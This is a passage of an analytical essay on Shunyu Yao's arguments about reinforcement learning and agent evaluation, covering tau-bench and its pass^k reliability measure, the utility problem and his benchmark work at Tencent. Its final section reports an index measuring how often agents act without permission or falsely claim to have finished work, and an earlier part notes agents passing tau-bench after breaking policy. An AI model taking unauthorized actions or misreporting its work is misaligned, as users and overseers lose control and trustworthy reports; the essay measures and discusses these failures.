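A different challenge is that RL may not teach models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. They concluded that RL had mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach.

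This counts against the slogan but fits the rest of the essay fairly well. Yao argues that the priors matter most and the algorithm least. If so, RL should draw out abilities that pre-training had put there, which is also very useful in a product. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds only 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but a 2% success rate would be useless to someone who wants Operator to order groceries once. If RL raised that rate to 80%, the user would have a working agent even though the model had learned nothing new in the researchers' sense. Their experiments also covered problems in mathematics, code and images, not long tasks on the web, where an agent can pick up information that it never had in training.

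Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, largely agrees with Yao. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew says the fundamentals are already in place, and names them as Transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models), scaled-up pre-training and reasoning. Yao's list is nearly the same, but both worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The products are better evidence for the claim that one method works in many domains, because OpenAI used the same RL methods for o1, which reasons without browsing, for deep research, and later for an agent with a browser and a terminal. This doesn't show transfer between domains, which would require a test on a kind of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. The launch reports for CUA and deep research include no such test.

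Even the narrower claim has a limit. Edward Sun of the ChatGPT agent team said the method works on any task whose result the team can grade. Creative writing, one of Yao's five examples, is hard to grade, and so is much of deep research's work. A grader can check whether the agent found the right figure, but it is much harder to score whether a long report relied on the best sources and conveyed the right amount of doubt. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in both areas, among others, when it launched deep research.

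## What did he say about evaluation, and does the evidence bear him out?

Yao was working on how to test agents before he joined OpenAI. His 2024 benchmark, τ-bench, measured whether an agent could do the same simple job correctly every time. In April 2025 he argued that evaluation had become more important than training. Later evidence supports him on reliability, but is much less clear on his larger claim that unrealistic evaluation may explain why AI has had so little effect on the economy.

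### A test with a customer in it

Yao worked on τ-bench as an intern at Sierra, a startup that makes customer service agents for businesses. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, objected that existing benchmarks gave an agent all the information at the start and then left it alone. A real customer service agent has to get the details from the customer, look up records and follow company rules. τ-bench has a part for each of these:

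- GPT-4 plays the customer, working from instructions that the agent can't see.
- The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, which holds either a shop's orders or an airline's reservations.
- A written policy sets the rules, such as which tickets a customer can cancel.

In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is returning the water bottle and its messages include both amounts.

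A program scores each run by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent told the customer everything she asked for. The reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that processes the right return but tells the customer the wrong amount scores 0. This works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so the researchers ran agents on the tasks many times and rewrote any instructions that proved ambiguous.

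Scoring by the final state is fast and objective, and it allows the conversation to vary. But it doesn't measure how the agent reached that state. The researchers admit that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

### Measuring reliability with pass^k

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. That suits code, where a programmer can keep whichever attempt works, but a customer gets only one. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

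$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ means the average over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failures. For a single task with 8 successes in 10 attempts, the two measures quickly move apart.

| $k$ | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
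| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

When an agent fails two of ten attempts, only one of the 45 ways to pick eight attempts avoids both failures, which gives a score of 0.02. That is well below the roughly 17% chance ($0.8^8$) that an agent with a true success rate of 80% succeeds eight times in a row. But such an agent sometimes succeeds nine times out of ten, which scores 0.20, or all ten times, which scores 1.00, so its average score over many sets of ten attempts is 0.17. The estimate is therefore right on average but very noisy for a single task, and it needs many tasks to be useful.

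GPT-4o was the best model the researchers tested in 2024. It solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving the same shop task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. That is a poor result for a company with thousands of customers. Still, if every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and bad at others, which an average score can't show.

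GPT-4o also struggled to follow the rules. When the researchers removed the written policy, its score on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests it had mostly relied on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell by 22.4 points.

Yao's own method, ReAct, did worse than function calling, which is the built-in way for a model to use tools. It still did better than the same text format without the reasoning.

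### The utility problem

In *The Second Half*, Yao turned from customer service to AI as a whole. He wrote that AI had beaten the world champions at chess and Go and reached gold-medal level in the top mathematics and programming olympiads, but "the world hasn't changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP". He called this the utility problem and considered it the most important problem for AI.

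Yao says researchers have rewarded new methods more than new benchmarks. The paper that introduced the Transformer had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300. He thinks this used to be reasonable, because inventing a method was harder than choosing a task and a good method could work in many fields. Now that the field has a general recipe for training agents, he thinks a harder benchmark of the usual kind only adds another task for that recipe to solve. He wants researchers to question how tests work, and he gives two examples of testing habits that don't match real life.

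The first assumption is that agents work without people. A benchmark gives an agent a task, leaves it to work alone and then scores the result. In customer service, people usually exchange several messages rather than sending one long message and waiting ten minutes for a reply that settles everything.

The second is that researchers score every task independently and average the results. A software engineer at Google gets better at working on a codebase as she gets to know it, but an agent that fixes many bugs in the same codebase starts from nothing each time. Yao says that agents need long-term memory and that academic researchers lack benchmarks that would show this need.

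He concludes that "evaluation becomes more important than training" and that success will take skills closer to a product manager's. Under his plan, researchers would design tests around real-world usefulness, apply the recipe, and invent something new where it fails.

### Did these views come from OpenAI?

Yao's complaint that benchmarks test agents working alone already appears in the τ-bench paper of June 2024, and he cites τ-bench in the essay as one way to fix the problem. His interest in reliability is just as old, though oddly he doesn't mention it in the essay. In autumn 2024, before OpenAI released either of its agents, he was already worried about usefulness and told Latent Space that "perhaps the biggest question is application".

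Yao's complaint about independent scoring is a better candidate for an idea that came from his product work. His own τ-bench has this fault, since it treats repeated attempts as independent and gives the agent no chance to learn from one customer to the next. He may have changed his mind while working on products. But he was already interested in agent memory before the launches, and the essay's examples don't come from OpenAI. One is customer service, which was Sierra's business, and the other is an engineer at Google.

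The remark about product managers is what one might expect from someone who had just helped launch two products. OpenAI's launch material also includes evaluations he would have liked, such as repeated trials of Operator and a comparison of deep research's pass rate with the economic value of tasks. OpenAI hasn't said who designed these tests, so he could have influenced them, learned from them, or had nothing to do with them.

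### Reliability in 2026

When Yao spoke to Latent Space, he joked that τ-bench had no citations. Two years later, a team at Google built on the benchmark's reliability measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four similar questions.

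The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and across a whole family of questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with those mistakes than with text.

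This is good evidence that high averages still hide unreliability. It probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. They also tested single answers rather than agents, which might do worse because they have more chances to go wrong. An agent that needed 20 correct steps in a row and got each one right 97% of the time would finish only 54% of its tasks, unless it could notice and fix its errors.

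### The economy

The economic claim is harder to test. The obvious measure is productivity, usually output per hour of work, which should rise if AI lets people do the same work in less time.

But productivity figures can't isolate the effect of AI. Output per hour also depends on demand, on investment in other equipment, and on which industries are growing. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without AI. AI could be adding half a point while something else takes half a point away. The figures also leave out time that people save outside paid work.

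Even if the effect is small, evaluation may not be the reason. Companies would need time to reorganize their work around a new technology even with perfect benchmarks. Yao wrote only that the root cause "might be" the mismatch between tests and real life. A better test of his idea would be whether people are more likely to keep using products developed with realistic evaluations than products with similar benchmark scores developed without them.

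### Is training still what matters?

Models have improved a lot since April 2025, and better training is surely a large part of the reason. By September 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was more than double deep research's score at launch. Yao's own team at Tencent is investing heavily in large-scale RL and plans a much bigger model, according to Yicai Global's November 2026 report, *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks*. This looks like an odd use of money if evaluation matters more than training.

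Judging from the essay, Yao would probably reply that he never told anyone to stop training, though he has not said this in answer to the objection. He expects the recipe to keep working, and thinks new ideas are now more valuable in choosing what to apply it to. He could add that RL needs a way to score each attempt, so anyone who uses it to train an agent has already decided how to evaluate that agent.

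I think this reply works, but it makes his claim a more modest one, about where researchers should look for new ideas. That claim could be true even if most of the measured gains still come from more and better training.

### What he did at Tencent

Yao now leads work on Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, so he can put his views into practice. He discussed them in June 2026 in a public conversation with Tang Daosheng, a senior Tencent executive. According to *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨在AI产业大会上谈模型与产品Co-Design及信任建立* (2026), an account on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, he said he had joined Tencent because good problems were now scarcer than good methods, and the company's many products supplied such problems. He wanted evaluations to fit what the products need, and ranked practical value above leaderboard scores. Real users ask short, vague questions and then follow up several times, so their feedback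 exposes basic faults that benchmarks miss.

量子位's *姚顺雨现身！公开回应腾讯AI落后了吗？* (2026), an edited transcript of the same event, adds that the team greatly changed its data and evaluation for Hunyuan 3. Before its own model was ready, Yao sent his strongest post-training staff to improve Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, which was then using a model from DeepSeek. He argued that keeping up Yuanbao's daily users matters as much for building a good model as it does for the product. But people may keep using an app out of habit or because it flatters them, so a count of users, like an exam score, doesn't directly measure usefulness.

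Tencent also has a motive for playing down leaderboards, since a lab with lower scores will naturally say that scores don't matter much. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, reports that Yao used the same event to answer worries that the company had fallen behind. Yao has a good defense, though, because he made the argument while he was still at OpenAI.

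Yicai Global reports that Hunyuan stopped chasing leaderboards after Yao took charge. In a question session on Reddit in November 2026, users noticed that the team hadn't published results for its new Hy4 model on some common benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which Yao had helped create. The team answered that scores on these tests were saturated and that it reports results on newer, harder ones such as Agents' Last Exam. It relies on a range of internal evaluations during development.

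Tencent has dropped some old benchmarks but still uses benchmarks. Dropping them fits Yao's view that tests quickly lose their usefulness, but it makes Hy4 harder to compare with other models, and outsiders can't check the internal evaluations. Tencent also hasn't always put user experience first. When a user complained that Hy4 could take too long to respond, the team said that overlong reasoning was a known result of trying to maximize the model's intelligence. The team trained a cheaper version, Hy4 flash, to reason more briefly.

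Yao is also listed last among the many authors on *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper from Tencent and Fudan University. It tested whether models can learn from material they have never seen. Experts wrote 500 such "contexts", including the laws of a fictional country and the manual for an invented drone delivery system, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so memorized knowledge barely helped. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. Newer models may do better.

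CL-bench partly fixes the second habit that Yao criticized. In 51.1% of the tasks, the model needs the solutions to earlier tasks in the same context. But no context has more than 12 tasks, and the main score is the share of tasks solved, so CL-bench doesn't measure whether a model improves with familiarity, as the engineer at Google does. It also does little about the first habit, since the context contains everything the model needs and there is no customer to question.

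A second benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan, *CL-bench Life* (2026), is closer to the messy requests that Yao described in June. It has 405 tasks based on material such as group chats and personal archives, and the best of ten models solved 19.3% of them.

### Safety and alignment

Yao doesn't mention safety or alignment in *The Second Half*. He focuses on whether AI is useful, and a useful agent can still do harm. The τ-bench paper is more relevant to safety, because an agent that ignores company rules can be dangerous as well as unhelpful. But Yao and his colleagues say only that they don't believe the work directly harms society, and that real-world agents could have various consequences.

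字母榜's October 2026 column *坐在马化腾身旁的姚顺雨，拿到中国第一* treats Tencent's result on a new Alignment Index as proof that the essay was right. The index comes from Arena, a company that ranks AI models. It uses more than 90,000 real agent sessions to measure how often agents act without permission, attribute to users things they never said, or falsely claim to have finished work. A preview version of Tencent's Hy4 ranked fifth in the world and first among Chinese models. It acted without permission in 1.47% of sessions but falsely claimed to have finished in 13.24%, worse than the average of about 10%.

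An index based on real use is the kind of evaluation Yao asked for, and it can catch the unauthorized actions that τ-bench's scoring lets through. But the link to the essay is the columnist's own. The columnist also notes that Yao had headed Tencent's AI data department for less than a month when the ranking appeared, so his work there probably explains little of the result.
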